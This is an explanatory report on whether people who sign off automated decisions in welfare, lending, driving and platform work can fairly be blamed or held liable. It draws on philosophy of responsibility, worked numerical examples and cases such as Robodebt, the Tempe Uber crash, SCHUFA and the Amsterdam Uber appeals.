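# Liability of people who sign off automated decisions they cannot realistically refuse

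## What a signature on an automated decision does, and what refusing it takes

Many organisations let a computer work out decisions in areas such as welfare payments, insurance claims, loans, hiring and police work, but require a named person to record her approval before a decision takes effect. This report calls that person the signer and her act of approval the sign-off, whether it is a signature, a click or a certificate. If the decision is wrong, the signer can face a complaint, a disciplinary hearing, a lawsuit or a prosecution, sometimes over something she had no realistic way to stop. People who discuss such cases often run together three questions: whether the signer could have refused, whether she was blamed, and whether she should have been. The answers can differ, since a signer who had every chance to refuse may still escape blame.

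In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits officer works through a queue of overpayment decisions. Overnight, a program has compared what claimants declared with what employers reported to the tax office, calculated what each claimant owes and drafted the letters. Her screen shows a claimant's name, a debt of £1,840, a reason code and a button marked "approve". She clicks the button, and the agency sends the letter that evening with her name at the foot. A month later, the agency starts deducting the money from the claimant's payments.

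The claimant complains. The program had counted a one-off redundancy payment as a monthly wage. A complaints manager opens the file, finds the officer's name, the date, the time and the word "approved", and asks her why she approved the decision. The file doesn't record how long she had to review the case, whether she could open the wage records, or how her supervisor treats officers who send cases back.

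Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was similar in many ways. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, the scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

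### Required approval and monitoring

The letter in the invented case could not go out until the officer clicked. In many other systems, decisions take effect by default, and a person who is watching may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the required approval a gate and the power to step in a switch. They tell the two apart by imagining the process without the person. She is a gate if no decision could then take effect, and a switch if decisions would still take effect but she could have blocked or changed some of them.

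Suppose the agency changed one setting, so that letters went out at six o'clock unless someone stopped them. The officer would become a monitor instead of a signer, and her exposure would change. When a monitor misses an error, whoever blames her has to argue that she should have noticed it, whereas a signer has acted under her own name on every decision in the queue, including the wrong ones.

On Baum and Laux's account, a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, but clicking "approve" without judgement does not make a person an overseer. For that, she must be prepared for the task and in a position to intervene. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) would classify the benefits officer differently, by what she can change in the output. Someone who can only let the process finish or halt it is doing what they call trivial monitoring,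 whereas someone who picks among several options at the end has a say in the result. The officer is therefore indispensable to the decision but has almost no influence over its content. Both descriptions are right, and much of the trouble over liability comes from people assuming that the first rules out the second.

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them in a way that could change the result. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system that runs on such approvals "quasi-automation" because it is effectively automated. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for grading AI agents, similarly treats an agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate when approvals are a formality. UK data protection law now treats a decision as solely automated where there is "no meaningful human involvement" (*Unequal Uncertainty*,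 2025).

### The jobs a signature may do

"Approved" in the officer's file could mean at least four things. She may have attested to facts (these wages belong to this claimant) or authorised an action (recover the debt). The entry may only record who was at the desk at 10.42, or it may be there to give the agency someone to hold responsible for the decision later. A signature can serve several of these purposes at once, and a signer may believe it serves one while her employer relies on another.

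*Signature manifestations*, a section of US food and drug regulation in the eCFR, requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Under a rule like that, the complaints manager could at least see whether the officer had signed to show she had reviewed the debt or to take responsibility for it. Proof that she signed would still leave legal questions open. According to the United Nations guide to its model law on electronic commerce, signing a message does not by itself make it legally valid, and the article on attributing a message to its sender does not assign responsibility.

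Organisations also want a human involved for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles that include correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down, taking responsibility, and being a "warm body". An officer whose role is to put a human name on a letter may do it well without ever finding an error. If her employer disciplines her for missing one, it is holding her to an error-checking job that it may never have equipped her to do.

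### Five tests of the ability to refuse

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on how managers authorise decisions, holds that authorisation is "more than obtaining a signature". The approver needs to see where the uncertainty lies and have a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. A signer has the practical ability to refuse when she has the information, time and authority to withhold approval, "no" is an available option, and a reasonable person could bear the consequences of refusing. If any of these five conditions is not met, she does not have that ability.

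| Test | What the signer needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The evidence behind the output, and the training to read it | The officer sees the debt but not the wage records. |
| Time | Long enough to examine the case before it is due | The daily quota leaves her about a minute. |
| Authority | The power to withhold approval herself | Only a manager may reverse a calculated debt. |
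| An available "no" | A way to reject or hold the case | The only buttons are "approve" and "approve with comment". |
| Bearable cost | Consequences that a reasonable person could accept | Officers who return cases lose their contracts. |

The five tests mostly overlap with existing lists. Wagner's signs of quasi-automation include too little time, missing information, poor qualifications and no authority to change the decision. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier academic work: a means of overriding the system, relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer wants to prevent harm. Those conditions describe oversight that works, whereas the five tests cover only whether the person could have said no, so they leave out intentions. An officer who has the records, the time and a working "return" button, and who approves everything because she doesn't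 care, is a bad overseer, but she could have refused.

Who is at fault for Robodebt can depend on which conditions for effective oversight are applied. The EDPS treats it as a failure of intentions, because staff could in theory override the system but management's insistence on throughput gave them the wrong aims. The facts fit at least as well under tests of whether staff had time to refuse and what the consequences would be for them. On that reading, the fault lies with whoever set the targets.

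One of Wagner's signs is how much liability an organisation places on the human. The more it places, he argues, the likelier it is that the human is there to absorb it. Heavy liability is a sound reason for suspicion, but it can't be a test, because surgeons carry it and plainly do make decisions. Wagner also expects a real decision-maker to disagree with the machine regularly. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of automated outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. A low rate may mean that the reviewer is powerless, or that the system is usually right.

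Real workplaces tend to fail several tests at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that the system presented its results in a form they could hardly assess. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

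Refusing to approve a decision can have consequences for the person signing even if it doesn't lead to dismissal. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a recommendation for fear that it will later prove correct. If an officer cancels a correct debt, the mistake is hers alone, whereas the program shares her mistake if she approves an incorrect one.

A signer who passes all five tests can still approve a bad output through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. The narrower sense is more useful for judging blame, because following a computer that is usually right can be sensible.

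### One officer's day in numbers

The figures here are invented for illustration. An officer works a seven-hour day, which is 420 minutes. A proper review takes 12 minutes because she has to open the wage records and compare them with the claim, so she can review 420 ÷ 12 = 35 cases a day. Her quota is 400, which leaves 420 ÷ 400 = 1.05 minutes, or 63 seconds, for each case.

She could give 20 cases the full 12 minutes each, but that would take 240 minutes and leave about 28 seconds for each of the other 380. If 2% of the day's 400 outputs are wrong, there are 8 errors, and 20 cases picked at random will contain on average 0.4 of them. Reviewing every case properly would take 4,800 minutes, so the agency would need twelve officers instead of one. A refusal that takes 12 minutes to check and write up uses the time of more than eleven approvals, so even an officer with a working "return" button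 falls behind whenever she presses it.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. The EDPS notes that it takes much less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Sixty-three seconds might be enough for the photograph, but it is not enough for a disputed wage history. Some reviewers may have even less time. Wagner cites the EU's border agency as saying that guards decide whether a traveller is legitimate in an average of 12 seconds, and he doubts that they get much longer to weigh an algorithm's tip.

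Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives an economic reason why quotas drift this way. Another automated output costs very little to produce, but examining a disputed case takes as much human attention as before. As the volume grows, the reviewer stays formally responsible but loses the capacity to examine the cases. To check for this, an agency could log rejection rates and the seconds between display and click. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* counts both as evidence on whether approval is real.

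### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The officer's click was a cause of the wrongful debt, since without it the letter would have stayed in the queue. The rule that treated a one-off payment as a wage and the decision to buy the program were also causes. Causal responsibility in this sense is easy to incur, and many people share it. Whether she is morally responsible, and so deserves blame, depends on what she knew and what she could have done. She is legally responsible if a legal rule imposes a consequence on her, and such rules differ greatly in how much they depend on causal or moral responsibility.

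A person is negligent if she owes a duty of care and causes harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in her position would have taken. The 63 seconds matter in a negligence claim, although a court might answer that a reasonable officer would have complained about the quota. Strict liability requires no fault, so the person is liable for the loss however careful she was, unless the rule provides a defence. Professional discipline comes from an employer or a licensing body, which can reprimand, suspend or strike off a member even if no victim claims compensation. Criminal liability follows a prosecution by the state, and for serious offences the prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

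Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, employers often have to pay for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. The injured person can generally sue the employer as well as the employee. An employer may also give the signer an indemnity, a promise to cover her legal costs and damages. Neither protects her from losing her licence or going to prison. The agency may also be negligent in its own right, for example by setting a quota that no careful officer could meet.

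### Accountability transfer and responsibility gaps

The agency in the invented case is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. If the complaint ends with a warning on the officer's file and no change to the program, there has been an accountability transfer, in which blame moves from those who design, buy or run the system to the person who signs its outputs. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position, who has the blame but little of the control, a moral crumple zone.

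This transfer of responsibility can happen without anyone planning it. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examined a recruitment tool. The provider's statement of intended use left decisions to the recruiter, which encouraged human oversight but also, "intentionally or not", pushed responsibility towards the user. Contracts can shift responsibility more directly. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, counts contractual limits on liability among the things that distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause.

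A responsibility gap is a different problem, in which harm occurs but nobody can be held responsible, either because no person controlled or could have foreseen what the system did, or because investigators cannot trace which contribution mattered. Chiodo and colleagues observe that a simple approval at the end helps to close such gaps, since it ties the outcome to a person. When human and machine pass the work back and forth many times, the human has more influence, but investigators find it harder to trace a failure to any one step. A required signature therefore makes attribution clearest in arrangements where the signer may have had the least influence on the content of the decision.

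To tell a transfer from a gap, it helps to ask who could be blamed if the signer were left out. In the benefits case, the analyst who wrote the wage rule, the manager who set the quota and the agency that chose the program could each have acted otherwise. If the error had instead come from a pattern that a program learned from thousands of old cases, and that no competent tester would have found, there might be no one to blame except the officer. Her signature would then give the claimant someone to blame, though she would have had no better chance than anyone else of spotting the error.

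## Can someone be responsible for a decision they could not refuse?

To decide whether the officer deserves blame, philosophers usually start from two conditions for responsibility. A person must have controlled the actions that caused the outcome, and she must have been in a position to know what she was doing. Trystan Goetze sets out both conditions in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

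The five tests of the ability to refuse fit under these conditions. An officer lacks control if she has no authority, no working way to refuse, or no way to bear the consequences of refusing. She lacks knowledge if she can't see the wage records, and even if she can, 63 seconds a case is too little time to use them.

Whether someone could reasonably have refused depends on what they stood to lose and how much harm their approval could do. A bank clerk who hands over cash at gunpoint could have kept the drawer shut, but nobody blames her for the loss. Fear of losing a contract may excuse an officer who approves a doubtful debt of £1,840, but it would hardly excuse an engineer who certified a bridge she expected to fall.

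The officer's knowledge is also hard to assess, because she may know much more about her queue than about any one case in it. In the invented figures, 8 of her 400 daily approvals are wrong. After a few months she probably knows the rough error rate, but she can't tell which approvals are wrong. If she had a way to stop, she would be answerable for continuing to sign under those conditions. It is harder to hold her responsible for the redundancy-payment case in particular, because on her screen it looked like the 392 correct ones.

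### Frankfurt's objection

In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the assumption that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, but he still seems responsible, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what he did.

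Suppose an officer signs off debt letters at an agency whose software, without her knowledge, turns every rejection into an approval after an hour. She recognises a claimant she dislikes, sees that the debt is wrong and approves the letter with pleasure. Few people would excuse her, even though she could not have stopped the letter.

Being unable to refuse therefore doesn't excuse everyone. But Frankfurt proposed a replacement principle that still protects many signers: a person is not responsible for an act if she did it only because she could not have done otherwise. This covers an officer who doubts a debt, looks for a way to return it and finds only "approve", but not one who would have approved it even if she could have refused. Both leave the same entry in the file, so a complaints manager would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the officer had ever queried a case.

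Philosophers still argue over whether Frankfurt's example works. Black needs some early indication of what Jones will decide. If that indication guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones's choices are determined, which Frankfurt's opponents don't grant. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise at the last moment. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma. For signers, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because Frankfurt's replacement principle depends on why the officer signed.

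It also matters what she is held responsible for. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discuss a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped any rescue. He may deserve blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for failing to save the child. The spiteful officer is in a similar position. Her attitude and choice are her own, but the claimant would have received the same demand even if she had rejected it. Her attitude and choice might justify dismissing her, but they are a poor reason to make her repay the £1,840.

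### Earlier fault, silence and resignation

A drunk driver may be incapable of steering by the time he hits someone. People still blame him, because he was sober when he started drinking with his car keys in his pocket. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility for an act someone could not control back to an earlier act that they could. For the officer, the earlier act would be taking the job.

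Tracing works only if both conditions held at the earlier time. The driver knew the effects of drinking. But the officer may have expected to review 35 cases a day when she applied for her post, and a year later the agency may have raised the quota to 400. Manuel Vargas, a philosopher who has criticised tracing, argues that people often could not have foreseen where their earlier choices would lead. Tracing is more convincing for someone senior, such as a director who reads test results showing frequent errors, agrees to be the named approver and accepts a bonus for it. The director could easily have declined, and she knew what she was agreeing to.

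The officer soon learns about the quota, and from then on she could complain. Complaining is usually easier than refusing, so a signer who can't be blamed for approving a case may still be at fault for saying nothing about the conditions she works under. Her manager already controls the quota, and a written complaint would tell him what it does. He would then meet both conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge.

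This reply also has limits. If the manager would have ignored her, her silence didn't cause the wrongful debt, and it was a smaller fault than the claimant's loss suggests. A written protest can also count against the person who wrote it. If an officer warns in March that nobody can check a case in 63 seconds but keeps approving cases until December, her warning is evidence that she knew she couldn't check them properly.

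She could also resign, but so could almost every employee. If resigning counted as a way to refuse, a signer whose only button is "approve" would be as free as one who can reject any case. Whether resigning was a real option depends on what she would have lost and how bad the wrong was. Someone who learns that most of the fraud findings she signs are false has a strong reason to leave. The reason is weaker if 2% are false, because 392 of her 400 daily approvals are correct and her successor will presumably sign the eight wrong ones too. Resigning would end her own part in the scheme, but it wouldn't stop tonight's letter from going out.

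### Answering for a decision without being at fault

Some duties don't depend on fault. Goetze, on the Blog of the APA, starts with the example of parents, who can't control or predict everything their children do. If a child breaks a window with a ball, nobody blames the father as if he had thrown it, but people do expect him to apologise, explain and help put things right. Goetze attributes this duty to "moral entanglement", a tie so close that it is unclear where one party's agency ends and the other's begins. On this account, the people who build a computer system, and the employees who deploy and maintain it, should take responsibility for its decisions even if they don't meet the two conditions for blame.

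This fits the signer fairly well. Her name is on the letter, and blaming the computer is a bad answer to a claimant who writes in. She can apologise, say what she knows and push for a correction without admitting that she did wrong. But Goetze's duty also falls on the developers and the rest of the institution, so it gives no reason to single her out. Fulfilling it also takes resources. Goetze wants the responsible people to explain the system's decisions and to replace a system that nobody can explain, and an officer who can't open the wage records can do neither. If her agency expects her to answer to claimants, it has to give her the means to do so.

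The larger danger is that the organisation treats her answer as an admission. In the invented case, the complaints manager's question, "why did you approve this?", could lead to an explanation or to disciplinary action. A role can carry a duty to answer, but that duty doesn't justify a fine, a dismissal or a conviction. Those penalties are justified only if the person had control and knowledge, or if a separate argument shows that punishing someone without them does enough good.

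### Elish's moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame the nearest person without much attention to either condition. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents she examines, the human operator takes the blame while the technology keeps its reputation. She works from accident reports and American press coverage, and she limits her claim to perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

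Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error, although managers had known for weeks about the filter problem that started it. The presidential commission described systemic causes but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

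Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A deployer can set up an approval screen in the same way, so that if the program calculated the debt as specified and the officer approved it, any error counts as hers.

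Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. She suggests several reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the fault. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the machine had failed to do what its designers intended.

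By those criteria, a benefits officer might or might not be blamed. Wrongful debts come to light slowly, like the overdoses, and her screen shows no sign of error. But the program applied its wage rule exactly as written, and the file records her name and the time she signed off. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this kind of blame occurs.

Two cases in the law review article by Crootof and colleagues suggest that whether someone is held responsible depends partly on who investigates. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing first blamed the pilots. Outside investigators then found that the automated flight-control system was flawed and that Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about it. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost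 track of which station was steering. The US Navy investigated itself. It charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the ship's navigation system across its destroyers.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its programmers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and gave its first warning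 with 0.2 seconds left. The driver began looking down 6 seconds before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. Elish reports that this braking would have been expected to stop the car in time. Police nevertheless said the driver was probably streaming a television programme, and within days the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

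The law treated the company and the driver differently. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and that the law failed to hold the company accountable at all. Uber still resolved the civil claim with a settlement, possibly without admitting fault, while its employee was prosecuted.

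The case is a weaker model than it looks for people who can't refuse, because the driver could have braked. The warning came too late to help, but she would not have needed it if she had been watching the road. Htin replies that her distraction was predictable, because people who passively monitor a reliable machine lose attention and look for stimulation. That is a good argument for blaming Uber as well and for judging her less harshly, but it doesn't show that she had no control.

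An officer who can only click "approve" or "approve with comment" has less control than the driver had, however alert she is. But she has more time to think about her situation and complain about it, so the argument from silence is stronger against her. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which a driver would "sign off" on a lane change by clicking the turn signal. That driver could decline by doing nothing, and the car would stay in its lane. If the benefits officer does nothing, the case may just go to her supervisor with a note that she is behind.

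### Why organisations keep a human in the process

Crootof and colleagues list "to allocate liability or censure" as one of the human's roles. They observe that it often overlaps with correcting errors, because the person who checks a decision is also the last one able to change it. An organisation that assigns her one role may therefore give her the other as well. They also describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that computers handle unusual cases badly and humans handle them well, so they add a human, but they pay too little attention to whether a human in that position, with that screen and that workload, can still do what humans are good at.

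Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the overseeing these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. Crootof and colleagues report his view that oversight requirements can legitimise faulty government algorithms whatever role lawmakers intended for the human. Agencies and vendors then find it easier to avoid accountability. Green wants institutional oversight, so that an agency would have to answer for its choice of system instead of relying on whoever approves the outputs.

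Michigan's unemployment agency provides evidence for and against Green's argument. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what review achieved, but these figures make it hard to argue that the reviewers were useless. But a process that falsely accuses people 44% of the time should not be running at all, even with a reviewer. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every fraud determination. If the reviewers do no better than before, they will be putting their names to many false accusations, which is what Green warns about.

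Chiodo and colleagues raise a similar concern using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. They treat the automated system as a machine that can pause and query a human. A query is "real" only if the human's answer can change the set of possible results. In trivial monitoring, their weakest arrangement, there are no real queries, but the human can still halt the machine. If she can't do that either, then under their definitions she is outside the loop. A signer who cannot withhold approval therefore has less influence than the weakest overseer in their scheme, even though her name is on the decision.

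They sort failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They assign parts of the Uber crash to all five. The benefits case also spans several categories, since the wage rule is a machine failure, the quota is a workflow failure, and the missing wage records are an interface failure. The categories come from their consultations with start-ups and from earlier literature, so they help a designer look for problems but don't show how common each kind is. Listing "lacking courage" as a human failure is questionable, since an officer who approves because colleagues lost their contracts for refusing is responding to something her employer did.

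From this they argue that courts shouldn't use the human as a scapegoat to shield companies, unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. When human and machine work so closely together that nobody can trace the error, they suggest borrowing from British asbestos cases, in which workers with mesothelioma could not prove which employer's fibres had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months, because victims could not recover full compensation if some of their employers had gone out of business. For automated decisions, dividing liability in proportion to control would protect the signer, who had little of it, but a claimant might likewise recover less if the vendor had gone bankrupt.

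### The case for making signers liable

Personal liability still gives someone a reason to check the decision, which is the best argument for it. If nothing happens to the officer when she approves a wrongful debt, she has less reason to open the wage records even when she has time. Goetze quotes an IBM slide from 1979 saying that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. A claimant who can name a person also has someone to question, and a signer who expects to be questioned may start questioning the decisions herself.

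American lawyers often describe the incentive with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Htin applies this to a doctor who must verify an AI tool that finds tumours from patterns no human eye can see. Her burden "approaches infinity", because no amount of effort would let her check the output. Htin concludes that the law should place duties on the developer and the deployer, who can make the output checkable with far less effort.

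Liability also has to reflect how rarely errors come to light. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models firms that promise to pay clients if their human oversight fails. To compensate clients fully, the promised sum must be at least the loss divided by the probability that the client can prove the failure. If clients can prove a $100,000 loss half the time, the firm must promise $200,000. But a promise isn't credible if it exceeds the firm's reachable capital. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, is writing about companies, but an individual with a salary and a mortgage reaches the same limit much sooner.

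### An illustration of what more liability can do

Suppose a signer compares what approving may cost her with what refusing will cost her. She refuses when

probability of error × chance that the error surfaces × liability > cost of refusing.

The figures in this example are invented. One output in a hundred is wrong, half of the errors eventually surface, and each error that surfaces costs the signer $50,000. Refusing costs her $1,000 in lost time, missed targets and trouble with her manager. If she can't examine the cases, she can't tell them apart, so each signature carries the same expected liability of 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $250. That is less than the $1,000 cost of refusing, so she approves everything.

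A legislature that wants her to be more careful might raise the liability to $250,000. Each signature would then carry an expected liability of $1,250, and she would refuse everything. She switches from approving everything to refusing everything at $200,000. No level of liability makes her refuse only the wrong decisions, because she can't tell which they are. Making refusal cheaper doesn't help by itself either. If each refusal cost her $200, she would refuse everything under the original liability.

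If she now has a review that catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs, alarms occur in 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75% of cases. The chance that an output is wrong is 0.008 ÷ 0.0575, or about 13.9%, after an alarm and 0.002 ÷ 0.9425, or about 0.21%, without one. At the original $50,000, her expected liability is $3,478 after an alarm and $53 without one, so she refuses the flagged cases and approves the rest.

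| Per 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong | Cases refused | Errors approved | Correct outputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, liability of $50,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| No review, liability of $250,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Review, liability of $50,000 | 575 | 20 | 495 |

With the review in place, the signer behaves the same way at any liability between $14,375 and $942,500. Most of her refusals are still mistaken because false alarms outnumber real ones by about six to one, so someone has to check the refused cases again.

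The illustration also supports part of the argument for liability. With liability of $50,000, the review lowers her expected cost per case from $250 to $107.50, so she will use it only if she values the lost time and missed targets at less than $142.50 a case. At $200,000, the review saves her $742.50 a case, and she would accept a much slower check. With no liability or other reason to care, she wouldn't check at all. Above $200,000, the saving starts to shrink because she can always protect herself by refusing everything.

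The calculation assumes that she weighs risks evenly, that she could pay, that no indemnity covers her, and that she is liable for every error that surfaces, however careful she was. These assumptions matter in practice. If a careful review were a defence, for example, she would have more reason to review carefully, but also more reason to make a hurried review look careful in the file.

Greater liability can give a signer a reason to check wage records she is able to open, but it can't give her access to other records or more time for review. If her screen has no option to refuse, she will approve every case whether the penalty is $50,000, $250,000 or any other figure, and a higher penalty only increases what she stands to lose.

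## What current law asks of the signer, and who pays

Whether the benefits officer gets enough time and a working "return" button depends largely on what the law requires of her agency. European and British law have one set of rules for deciding when a human approval counts as a real decision and another for deciding who bears the loss when the decision is wrong, and the two hardly refer to each other. A court can find that the officer's click was too cursory to count as human involvement, and her employer can still dismiss her for approving the decision.

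### When an approval counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented to it. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, she can still give her view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

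The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to employ signers. If the officer's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply to the debt letter. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, notes that such review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a task that data protection law imposes. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines that rule out token gestures and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

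The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose score was at issue. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data behind that information. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

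The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the score could itself be the decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation amounted to automated profiling. For the score's effect on the applicant, they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22, and the applicant could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would not have the information. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

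The judgment hardly mentions the bank employee who turned down the loan. Her involvement did not stop the score from being an automated decision, and the court had no reason to consider whether she had done anything wrong. The court also set no numerical threshold for how "strongly" a lender must draw on a score. If a bank follows the score 98% of the time, its staff may never check it, or they may check it and agree. The court's reasoning could apply in both cases because it depends on how far the score determines the outcome.

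Chiodo and colleagues read the SCHUFA case as one in which a human who seemed to be choosing the result was only monitoring it. They suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided the violation by involving the human at more stages. But that human worked for the bank, so SCHUFA could not have redesigned her job on its own.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber's software scanned for signs of fraud, and a risk team of Uber employees in Kraków then decided whether to deactivate the driver's account. Internal rules required the team to examine facts beyond the software's output, and two members had to agree. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

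On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

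WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver before making its final decision. The summary ends by saying that humans were meaningfully involved in every case. This contradicts both its own account of the court's reasoning and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), which reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on human review.

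Uber lost largely because it offered too little evidence that the Kraków staff's checks were meaningful. The court did not find that the staff had skipped them. Requiring two employees to agree didn't help, because both can approve an output without properly reviewing it. The court accepted an interview as enough human involvement in the remaining driver's case, although an interview doesn't prove that the interviewer had the time or the freedom to disagree with the software.

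A linked judgment on the same day concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, its drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how Ola allocated journeys. The drivers won that appeal too, but their case was mostly about access to information and is less relevant to reviewers.

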